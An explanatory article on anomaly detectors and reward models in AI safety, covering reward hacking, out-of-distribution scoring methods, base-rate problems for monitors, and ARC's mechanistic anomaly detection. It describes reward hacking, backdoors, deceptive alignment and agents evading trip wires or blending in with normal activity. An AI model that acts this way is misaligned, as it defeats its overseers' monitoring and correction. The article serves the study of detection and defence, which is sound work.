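# Anomaly detection and reward modelling in AI safety research

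## What anomaly detectors and reward models do

An anomaly detector is a program that flags cases that differ from a collection of normal ones. A reward model is a program that reads an answer and returns a number estimating how good people would judge it to be. AI safety researchers apply both to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use a reward model during training to push a language model towards answers people prefer. They use an anomaly detector during training or afterwards to find when the language model behaves unusually.

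### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units (neurons) joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training adjusts these strengths, which are called weights or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, divides AI development into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product.

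Once developers have gathered and cleaned the data, they begin pretraining. The network processes an immense amount of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting each next word. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, called a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, replied to the same words with the name and the dates of Bush's two terms.

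That further training is called post-training, and it usually starts with fine-tuning on examples. Developers show the model questions with good answers and train it to predict the answers word by word, much as in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answers, something scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a reward model or from an ordinary program. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) writes that fine-tuning teaches form, training against a learned judge such as a reward model teaches taste, and training against a program such as a software test teaches judgement.

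OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022, using roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, by Lambert's account. The quantities have since grown considerably. Tülu 3 used about a million examples and about a million pairs of compared answers. Some recent recipes use reinforcement learning to train several specialist copies of a model separately, then train a single model to imitate them. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had nine specialists. Many separate scores can therefore influence a finished model.

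Before deployment, developers add other software around the model, such as a chat interface, web access and filters. After deployment, they monitor its behaviour and often fine-tune it again, so the later stages repeat.

### Where the reward model enters

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action in each situation. Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the possible actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the policy is the model.

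Nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards clear explanations or tactful replies, as anyone can for the thermostat, so developers use a reward model instead. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Developers usually build it from a copy of the fine-tuned language model, adding a small layer that converts the network's final internal state into a score. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, so that the answer people preferred gets the higher score (the usual formula for this is the Bradley-Terry loss). Adding ten to every score would change nothing, so only the differences between scores are meaningful, and a single score doesn't measure an answer's quality.

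During reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the policy's weights to raise the scores. No person needs to read the answers. Because the score only approximates human judgement, a policy optimized strongly enough can raise it without improving the answers. To limit this, developers usually subtract a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the policy's current output probabilities and its original ones.

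### The boat race and reward hacking

The best-known illustration of that problem comes from a video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent (a program that takes actions) trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the points would reflect progress round the course.

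The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players. DeepMind (2020) later explained the result as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of giving some reward on the way to a goal instead of only at the end. The learning itself had worked correctly, but the points for targets had made circling a better strategy than racing.

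This is reward hacking: getting a high reward without doing what the designer wanted the reward to measure. Six months before the blog post, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) had listed it as one of five research problems. The others were harmful side effects, oversight that takes too many resources to apply often, unsafe exploration, and inputs unlike those in training. The paper's running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, the robot can close its eyes. If its reward depends on how much bleach it uses, because using bleach normally goes with clean floors, it can pour bleach down the drain. The paper argued that such cases share general causes, which blaming careless designers would overlook.

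A learned reward was one proposed solution. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) suggested learning what to achieve from the user's feedback, then learning how to achieve it by training a policy. This plan assumed that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. For example, a person who could never win the boat race can still see that a boat going in circles is not racing.

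A learned reward can be hacked too. Leike and colleagues describe an Atari experiment by Ibarz and others, who trained a reward model, froze it, and then trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score on the reward model rose while its true game score fell sharply. Leike and colleagues called such reward hacking possibly the greatest weakness of the whole approach. It is also hard to rule out by definition, because people sometimes want an agent to find an unexpected route to a high score. Their example was the 37th move in one of AlphaGo's games, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in the program's favour.

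### Where a detector can sit

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with the 2016 list, gave anomaly detection its own place on the research agenda. The paper divided ML safety into withstanding hazards, identifying them, steering AI systems, and reducing dangers in the systems' surroundings. It placed anomaly detectors under identifying hazards. Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind organisations like those that run nuclear power plants and air traffic control, where an early warning lets a human operator step in.

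A detector needs a trusted set, which is a collection of cases on which people know, or assume, that the model behaves normally. It gives each new case an anomaly score, which is how far the case departs from the trusted set by some measure. The user chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every case that scores above it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) formalizes this setup. A defender receives a finished network without knowing how it was trained, and has a trusted set of *n* input-output pairs, {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)}. For each new input, the defender must decide whether the output came from the same internal processes as the outputs in those pairs. This task is called mechanistic anomaly detection.

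What counts as a "case" determines where the detector sits. The simplest place is the model's input, where the detector flags out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the model's training data. The cleaning robot would receive such inputs if it moved from an office to a factory floor. Many chatbots already filter their inputs, but these filters usually detect known kinds of harmful content, whereas an anomaly detector flags anything unfamiliar.

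A detector can also use the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp et al., 2026) flags inputs that push neurons outside the range of values they normally take on ordinary data. The model computes these values anyway, so the check adds almost no computation.

Anomaly detectors can also examine a model's outputs, which for an AI agent include its actions. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that summarises each action an agent takes and looks for kinds of action that are more common in one group of agents than in others. The idea came partly from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which found that powerful models from OpenAI's o3 onwards hacked their rewards in much more sophisticated ways than weaker ones had. Many differences between agents are legitimate differences in strategy, so a person decides whether the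 differences the tool finds are a problem.

During reinforcement learning, a detector can monitor training episodes, each consisting of one attempt at a task and its score. Amodei and colleagues proposed a simple version called a trip wire, in which developers deliberately leave in a loophole, monitor it, and stop the agent if it exploits the loophole. They noted that a capable enough agent might recognise the trap, avoid it and do its damage less visibly.

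Finally, a detector can examine the finished model as a whole. A model may contain a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition lock that works correctly except that it also opens for anyone wearing one particular piece of jewellery, which ordinary testing will almost never include. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a detector that searches for such behaviour without information about the trigger or what it sets off. The researchers tested it on 518 groups of prompts. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts and labelled which ones were relevant to each backdoor, so any bias in its judgement carries over into the results.

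### Why the two are complementary

A reward model is trained on people's comparisons of answers, so it contains information about what they want, but it is dependable only on answers resembling the ones they compared. Leike and colleagues saw no principled solution to this and suggested a fallback, in which a detector flags unfamiliar inputs and a human makes the decision instead. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using anomaly detectors to identify models that deceive people to win their approval.

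An anomaly detector needs only a record of ordinary behaviour, without labels for good and bad, so it can catch a failure that nobody thought to label. One expert interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information might reveal an AI system slipping out of human control, considered anomaly detection the best available way to find previously unseen threats.

The boat race shows what each component would miss. Judged by points, the circling boat was excellent. A detector with a trusted set of human races would very likely have flagged it, but might well have flagged a brilliant new racing line too. How well the detector works also depends on the choice of trusted set. If that set had come from the trained agent's own runs, circling would have been normal and a finished race would have been the anomaly.

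Anomaly detection may also have limits. The expert who recommended it in *Signals in the Noise* warned that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend in with normal activity. Other interviewees pointed to cybersecurity, where human-compiled lists of known threats have historically worked better than automatic flags for anything unusual.

### Hits, false alarms and AUROC

A flag on an anomaly is a true positive, and a flag on a normal case is a false positive. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of anomalies that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of normal cases that it flags. Both rates depend on the threshold. Suppose a detector gives four anomalous cases the scores 9, 7, 6 and 3, and five normal cases the scores 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1.

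| Flag every score above | Anomalies caught | Normal cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 5.5 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 2.5 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

Researchers often compare detectors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that the detector gives a random anomalous case a higher score than a random normal one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one anomalous and one normal case. The anomaly with score 9 outranks all five normal cases, those with 7 and 6 outrank four each, and the one with 3 outranks two. The anomalous case therefore scores higher in 15 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1.

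A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless in practice, because real anomalies are often rare. If 100 of a million conversations are anomalous, a detector that catches 90% of them with a 1% false positive rate raises 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is real. Hendrycks and colleagues warned of the likely result, alarm fatigue, in which operators who see mostly false alarms stop paying attention to them.

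## Measuring how far a case lies from normal data

A typical anomaly detector uses a statistical description of the trusted set, such as its average and spread, and scores new cases against it. Methods differ in what they measure and what they assume about normal data. Researchers developed the standard methods between 2016 and 2022, mostly on image classifiers, and have since tested them on large language models.

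### Output confidence

The simplest score needs no fitting. A classifier, which is a network that sorts inputs into categories, computes a number zₖ for each category k and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax formula:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses the highest probability a network assigns to any class as its confidence, and treats low confidence as a sign of an out-of-distribution input. This assumes that a network is less confident on inputs unlike its training data.

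The assumption holds only loosely. Because the formula uses exponentials, a modest lead for one category produces near-certainty. With two categories, a lead of 5 gives a probability of 99.3%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Real digits usually scored higher, so the score separated noise from digits fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.90. The score did much worse when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the familiar ones. When a program trained on the *Wall Street Journal* to label parts of speech was given text from blogs, the AUROC for spotting that text was 0.61.

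Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no adjustment to the formula can fix this. Confidence measures how strongly the network favours one label over the others, not whether the input belongs to any of the categories. A network trained only on cars and trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog happens to share the features that separate trucks from cars. It can also give low confidence to a blurry but ordinary photograph of a car.

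Language models assign a probability to each next token (a word or part of a word), so the usual equivalent is perplexity, which is high when the model gives a text's tokens low probabilities. Its logarithm is the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) found that perplexity was competitive with other standard scores on a translation model, with an average AUROC of 0.72. On a summarisation model its AUROC was only 0.64, far below those of scores based on activations. Their explanation is that a sentence largely determines its translation, while an article has many good summaries, so a summariser is uncertain even on ordinary articles.

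### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, looked at activations instead of final probabilities. Their score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the average while allowing for how the activations normally vary together. For a list of activations x, its square is:

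d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the trusted set, and Σ is its covariance matrix, a table of how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together.

Take just two neurons, with mean (0, 0) and covariance matrix [[4, 1.8], [1.8, 1]]. The first neuron's variance is 4, the second's is 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so the two activations nearly always rise and fall together. The points (2, 1) and (2, −1) are both about 2.24 from the mean in ordinary distance. Inverting the matrix turns the formula into:

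d² = (x₁² − 3.6x₁x₂ + 4x₂²) / 0.76

This gives 0.8 / 0.76, or about 1.05, for (2, 1) and 15.2 / 0.76, or 20, for (2, −1). Each activation at (2, −1) is ordinary on its own, but the combination doesn't fit the usual pattern.

If normal data follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions), these distances can be converted into p-values, which give the probability that a normal case would lie at least as far out. In two dimensions the p-value is exp(−d²/2), or about 0.59 for (2, 1) and 0.00005 for (2, −1). A developer could therefore choose a false positive rate and calculate the threshold from it. But the conversion depends on the number of dimensions. With 4,096 activations, a common number in a mid-sized language model, normal cases have an average squared distance of 4,096, so a squared distance of 20 would be far below normal.

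Real activations often don't follow a Gaussian distribution, so developers usually set the threshold by experiment. They score normal cases that they didn't use for fitting, then choose a threshold that, say, 1% of those cases exceed. Very low false positive rates require a lot of data, because few normal cases score above the threshold. At a rate of 0.1%, only ten out of 10,000 do.

Lee and colleagues fitted a separate mean for each image category, with one covariance matrix shared by all, and used the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean. In one test they trained a network on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then showed it pictures of house numbers. With a threshold that let 95% of normal photographs through, softmax confidence caught 32% of the house numbers, an existing refinement of it caught 87%, and the Mahalanobis distance alone caught 55%. Combining distances from several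 layers raised the Mahalanobis figure to 91%, while slightly altering each input to widen the gap between normal and abnormal images raised it to 92%. Doing both raised it to 96%.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, examined why the method works well on some image classifiers and badly on others. The method assumes that each category's activations are Gaussian and that all categories have the same covariance. In the classifiers where it failed, the overall size of the activations varied far more than these assumptions allow, and inputs with large activations got high anomaly scores whether or not they were unusual. Plain black images, which produce small activations, could pass as normal. Müller and Hein divided each activation vector by its length, keeping only its direction, before fitting and scoring. Across 44 classifiers, with thresholds that flagged 5% of normal images, this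 cut the average share of missed anomalies from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 52.7% for softmax confidence.

### Screening requests at Anthropic

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) later used the same distance as one of its detectors, and researchers have also applied it to the activations of reward models. In an early application to chatbots, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the distance could pick out harmful requests without having been fitted on any (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022).

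They had one set of prompts from people seeking help and another from people trying to elicit harmful answers. They fitted a mean and covariance matrix to a language model's activations on the help-seeking prompts only. Their score was the squared Mahalanobis distance minus a second version that ignores correlations between activations. In the two-neuron example, the second version gives 2²/4 + 1²/1 = 2 for both points, so the scores become about −0.95 and 18. The subtraction reduces the effect of activations that are merely large and keeps the effect of unusual combinations.

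The best AUROC was about 0.85, from the middle layers of the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. When Bai and colleagues gave the detector ten examples of harmful prompts, its AUROC rose to 0.94. With the same ten examples, a model of only 13 million parameters reached 0.86, so a few labelled examples helped more than making the model 4,000 times larger. Bai and colleagues liked the unlabelled version because it could reject any request unlike the help-seeking ones, including kinds of harm for which nobody had collected examples. They acknowledged that it was clearly worse at finding harmful requests specifically.

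### Nearest neighbours and reconstruction error

A single mean and covariance matrix describe the data as one cluster. Suppose normal cases form two tight clusters, one around −5 and the other around 5. Their mean is 0, so a case at 0 gets the lowest possible Mahalanobis distance, even though no normal case lies near it.

Nearest-neighbour detectors avoid this problem by comparing a new case directly with the trusted cases:

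s(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖

Here x₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest trusted case, and the bars denote ordinary distance. Using the tenth closest case instead of the closest, for example, keeps one odd trusted case from making its whole neighbourhood look normal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) applied the idea to neural networks' activations, after scaling them to equal length. The method doesn't assume any particular shape for normal data, but it requires storing and searching the trusted cases. It also assumes that they cover normal behaviour densely enough that every normal case has close neighbours.

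Another approach is to train a network called an autoencoder, which converts its input into a simpler code (E) and then rebuilds the input from that code (D). The anomaly score is the reconstruction error:

s(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

An autoencoder trained on normal data learns regularities that help it reconstruct those data. The method assumes that anomalies lack these regularities, so the autoencoder will reconstruct them poorly. If the autoencoder can reconstruct almost any input well, the reconstruction error no longer helps distinguish anomalies from normal data.

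Hendrycks and Gimpel tested an earlier, related method on a speech recogniser. They added a component that rebuilt the input, then trained a scorer to tell clean recordings from artificially noisy ones. On recordings with background noise from airports, streets and restaurants, and on Chinese speech, the scorer's average AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.80 for softmax confidence. However, the scorer was trained on distorted examples, so it used more information than a description of normal data.

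### How the methods compare on language models

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, fitted detectors to the activations of six language models on safe inputs only, then tested them on three kinds of unsafe behaviour. They compared the Mahalanobis distance and other standard methods with two of their own, both of which use a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given input. In some of the models, 4,096 activations became 16,384 features, of which about 100 were nonzero at a time.

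Chen and colleagues clustered the safe inputs by feature similarity, then assigned each new input to the nearest cluster. One of their methods adds up the differences between the input and the cluster's centre, using only the features that are most often active on safe inputs. The other uses an autoencoder adapted to that cluster and measures how badly it rebuilds the activations. The table gives AUROCs and includes, for comparison, a supervised classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe examples.

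| Language model | Mahalanobis distance | Distance from cluster centre | Cluster reconstruction error | Supervised classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.982 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.993 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913 | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.983 |

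The 2018 method still performs well. On four of the six models, it scores within 0.025 of the better of the two new methods, but it falls well behind on GPT-oss. The supervised classifier does best on all six models, though Chen and colleagues warn that it may miss new kinds of harm.

All the detectors did worst on the smallest model, which suggests that the quality of the activations matters at least as much as the formula. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao, 2025) found a similar pattern across many text datasets. The language model used to turn the text into numbers had a large effect, while elaborate neural-network detectors did no better than nearest neighbours.

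A detector's performance also depends on how it condenses a long text. Each token has its own activations, and many detectors average them. Hofmann and colleagues show how this can hide an anomaly, using texts of two tokens. In normal texts the tokens lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and in anomalous ones near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both averages are about (0, 0), so the difference disappears. Their method instead learns which tokens to weight more heavily. They tested it on a summariser trained on BBC articles, using articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* as anomalies. The AUROC was 0.97, against 0.69 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.54 for nearest neighbours. On the translation model the gains were small.

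Some detectors score well for trivial reasons. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested a detector that separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.92. When Saghir compared only messages of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.53, because the detector had mostly been relying on length.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether these scores help in safety monitoring. Developers often deploy a chatbot alongside a guard model, a classifier that reads conversations and flags unsafe ones. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on data that excluded seven kinds of failure, including extreme flattery, scheming and lying about the use of software tools, then tested them on those failures. On average, a guard model alone caught 39%. Adding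 detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance and perplexity raised this to 45%, a bigger gain than they got from using a guard model 20 times larger.

### When harm is rare

Feng and colleagues set their thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, which would mean about 100,000 false alarms in 10 million conversations. A far better detector might catch 99% of harmful conversations and wrongly flag only 0.1% of the others. If 10 of the 10 million conversations were harmful, it would raise about 10 true alarms (10 × 0.99) and about 10,000 false ones (9,999,990 × 0.001), so roughly one flag in a thousand would be correct.

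The same result follows from a formula for odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate / false positive rate)

Before the flag, the odds that an interaction is harmful are about 1 to a million. The flag multiplies them by 0.99 / 0.001 = 990, which brings them to about 1 to 1,000. The base rate matters even when a p-value is tiny. The point (2, −1) had a p-value of 0.00005, yet 10 million normal cases would include about 450 at least as extreme.

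Published tests rarely reveal the problem, because anomalies are common in them. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) lists tests in which attacks made up 16.5% to 59% of cases. At 16.5%, more than 99% of the imaginary detector's flags would be correct.

Suppose reviewers have time to read only 100 flagged interactions. If they pick them at random from the 10,000, they will most likely find nothing harmful, since the expected number of harmful interactions is 0.1. Starting with the highest scores helps only if harmful interactions score higher than the strangest harmless ones. The developer could instead raise the threshold until only about 100 harmless interactions exceed it, a false positive rate of 0.001%, but the detection rate would fall too. If it fell to 50%, reviewers would find 5 harmful interactions among about 105 flags, and the other 5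 would go unflagged. For this team, the relevant figure is the detection rate at a false positive rate of 0.001%, and measuring that reliably would take millions of normal cases.

A second check can reduce the number of false alarms that reviewers receive. The first detector must use little compute because it runs on everything, but a slower check, such as a language model that reads the whole interaction, needs to run only on flagged interactions. If this check passes on 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, it multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by another factor of 95. Reviewers then receive about 9.4 true alarms and 100 false ones, so roughly one alarm in twelve is real. This works only if the two stages make different mistakes. If an unfamiliar language or subject confuses both, many more false alarms will get through. The second check also cannot catch harmful interactions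 that the first detector missed.

### Unusual is not the same as harmful

Even a perfect measure of unusualness would flag many harmless cases. To measure these false alarms, Feng and colleagues included 500 harmless conversations that they had machine-translated into Swahili, which differed from the training data in language but not in content. They suggest adding harmless anomalies to the training data as these are found, so that they stop being anomalous. Outside AI, *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) gives the example of an odd pressure reading in a factory, which can come from a broken sensor or from a real change in the process. Sometimes a normal process also produces an extreme value.

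A filter can judge whether an input is unfamiliar separately from whether it is unsafe. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that fits one mean to known safe inputs and another to known unsafe ones, then measures an input's Mahalanobis distance to each. The filter marks an input far from both means as unfamiliar, without deciding whether it is unsafe.

Harmful cases can also look more normal than harmless ones. Saghir fitted a distance score to non-hateful tweets and tested it on hateful tweets of similar length. The AUROC was 0.44, which is worse than guessing, because hateful tweets tended to lie closer to the centre of the normal data. A classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.64 with the same measurements, so the activations contained useful information.

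Harmful cases can typically be closer to the centre of the normal data than normal cases are, because they are more alike. For any group of cases, the mean squared distance from a reference point equals the squared distance from that point to the group's centre, plus the group's variance. Suppose, in one dimension, that normal cases have their centre at 0 and a variance of 1, so their mean squared distance from 0 is 1. A harmful group with its centre at 0.5 and a variance of 0.5 has a smaller mean squared distance from 0, 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. Saghir found this pattern in the hateful tweets, and AUROCs slightly below 0.5 on other collections of toxic comments and on ironic tweets.

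Reversing the score would help in those cases, but a developer would need labelled harmful examples to know that. Without reversal, the same score detected spam with an AUROC of 0.74 on held-out messages of similar length. Reversing it there would have lowered the AUROC to 0.26.

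## Detecting outputs produced for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to determine whether a model produced an output for the reasons that normally lead it to such outputs, whereas the Mahalanobis distance and similar scores measure how far a case lies from normal data. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on the mathematical theory of AI alignment. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer.

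### The diamond in the vault

Suppose a diamond sits in a vault with several cameras, and a model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner could use the model to choose a security plan for which it predicts the cameras will still show the diamond. But some plans might let a thief take the diamond and feed the cameras a false picture, and the model could predict identical images for those plans. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes the general risk that an AI system will select actions whose predicted results only look good.

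Christiano and Xu proposed starting from a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. They would then use the model's weights and the kind of inputs it receives to explain why it predicts such consistent images. If the model simulates physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. For each new case, a detector checks whether this explanation still accounts for the prediction.

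If a thief swaps in a fake diamond between two frames of video, the image stays the same only because the thief built the fake to reflect light in the same way. If the thief tampers with the camera, it no longer captures light from the diamond. Even an atom-for-atom replica would break the normal explanation, which is that the atoms stay in place because small disturbances don't dislodge them. The swap is a huge disturbance that happens to leave the atoms arranged as before. Christiano and Xu suspected that nobody could steal the diamond and have it still appear on camera for the normal reason.

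### The formal version

Let f be a function that runs the model on an input and measures some property of its output, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On a training set D, f(x) varies around its mean, E[f]. For a new input x*, the detector must estimate how much of the deviation

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that explain the variation of f on D. Suppose the mean is 0.6 and the new input gives 0.9, a deviation of 0.3. If the usual reasons account for 0.28 of it, the case is normal. If they account for only 0.02, something else has raised the prediction.

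Detecting outputs produced for unusual reasons differs from detecting unusual inputs. Suppose a program outputs 1 if condition A or B holds, and B never held on D. An input that meets only B may look ordinary, and an output of 1 is ordinary too, but the program produced it for a reason that never applied on D. Conversely, a model may handle a very strange input in its usual way. *MAD Agenda*, a personal research note, gives the extreme example of a model with a hidden rule to kill all humans if the year is 2027. An input that mentions the year is not unusual.

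The note adds that a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, doesn't solve the problem. Like other classifiers trained on labelled examples, it may miss a reason that never occurred in its training data.

Christiano and Xu suggested testing detectors on ordinary behaviour that has more than one cause. For example, a language model may write that a character screams because the character is frightened or because the character is excited. A detector fitted only to frightened screams should flag the excited ones. They also suggested testing detectors on backdoors. Researchers have since tried both backdoored models and models with planted quirks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* found that detectors do well on only some tasks with the quirky models.

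### When there are several normal reasons

A real model will make the same prediction for many reasons, and even a carefully chosen training set may contain a few cases of tampering. Christiano and Xu therefore proposed a test that requires an upper limit, ε, on how much of the behaviour has bad causes, but does not require anyone to identify those causes.

Suppose the diamond appears safe for one of three reasons.

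| Reason the diamond appears safe | Share of training cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% |
| A locked door stops a thief | 9.99% |
| A thief tampers with the cameras | 0.01% |

If ε is 0.1%, any set of reasons that covers at least 99.9% of the cases could be the complete set of good ones. The only sets that qualify are all three reasons together and the first two, without tampering. For a new case, the detector finds the qualifying set that explains it worst. A case where a locked door stopped the thief passes, since both sets explain it fully. If the thief tampered with the cameras, the detector flags the case because the set without tampering explains none of it.

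The test would also flag rare but harmless reasons. If a guard dog had stopped the thief in 0.05% of the training cases, a qualifying set could leave out the dog. Christiano and Xu give a more extreme example in which a billion equally common mechanisms keep the diamond on camera and ε is one in a billion. A qualifying set could then leave out any one of the mechanisms. They considered such errors manageable because a cleaner training set would allow a smaller ε.

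### Heuristic arguments as reasons

This approach depends on a definition of "reason" that a computer can use. Requiring a mathematical proof would be too strict, since nobody expects to prove from a large network's weights that it will predict stable diamonds. ARC's candidate was the heuristic argument, a chain of estimates that starts from simple assumptions and changes when someone points out a relevant fact. The main assumption is that quantities are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. In an interview with Filan (2023), Xu discussed ARC's paper on this, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, and the hope that it would lead to a mathematical definition of a mechanistic anomaly.

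Mathematicians use such arguments for prime numbers. Near a million, about one number in 14 is prime. If the primality of n and of n + 2 were independent, both would be prime for about one n in 190. The same reasoning gives the same figure for n and n + 1, which is far too high because one of the two is always even. Accounting for this cuts the estimate for n and n + 1 to zero and doubles the estimate for n and n + 2. Further facts, such as divisibility by 3, refine the estimate for n and n + 2.

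Suppose the vault also has a pressure plate under the diamond, and that the camera and the plate each give a normal reading in 90% of cases. If the readings were independent, both would be normal in 81% of cases. If both are in fact normal in 90%, the diamond explains the extra nine percentage points, because both readings depend on it. An explanation of the model's predictions would account for many such gaps. A new case would be anomalous if the readings agreed for some reason other than the diamond.

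Covariance propagation is a simple heuristic argument for a neural network. It treats the activations in each layer as Gaussian and calculates their mean and covariance from those of the previous layer. In 2022, ARC was trying to detect backdoors in the special case where this calculation correctly predicts how much the model's output varies on the training set.

### A model that behaves well only during training

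Christiano and Xu hoped that the same method would catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because that serves some other goal. They imagined a video-prediction model whose goal is to maximize paperclip production. In training, it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive. Once deployed, it deliberately gives false answers to help a robot rebellion.

The same parts of the network may be active in both situations, but Christiano and Xu expected the answers to vary for different reasons. In training, the answers vary because the model's beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. After deployment, the answers vary with the model's strategy. A detector that could distinguish these two causes would flag the first dishonest answer, even if nobody knew what dishonesty would look like. The developer could then shut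 the model down and retrain it on that case.

Christiano and Xu acknowledged that this may be inadequate when a single failure, or even a temporary shutdown, would be catastrophic. *MAD Agenda* raises the same problem for people who depend on an AI system for something important.

### The nanobot defence

Benign behaviour can also be new. If the training set contains no attempted thefts, a clever defence against a thief is an unfamiliar reason for the diamond to appear safe, just as tampering is. Christiano and Xu called this a more severe problem than the errors involving rare reasons.

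*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (Matolcsi, 2025), a critique by a former ARC researcher, describes a thief who sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond. The AI guarding it builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place before it leaves the vault. Nanobots never appeared in training. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that any definition would class this defence as a usual reason for the diamond to appear safe while classing tampering as an unusual one. He suspected that even a new type of drill would set off false alarms, while others at ARC thought only much stranger events would. Nobody could settle the disagreement because there was no working algorithm.

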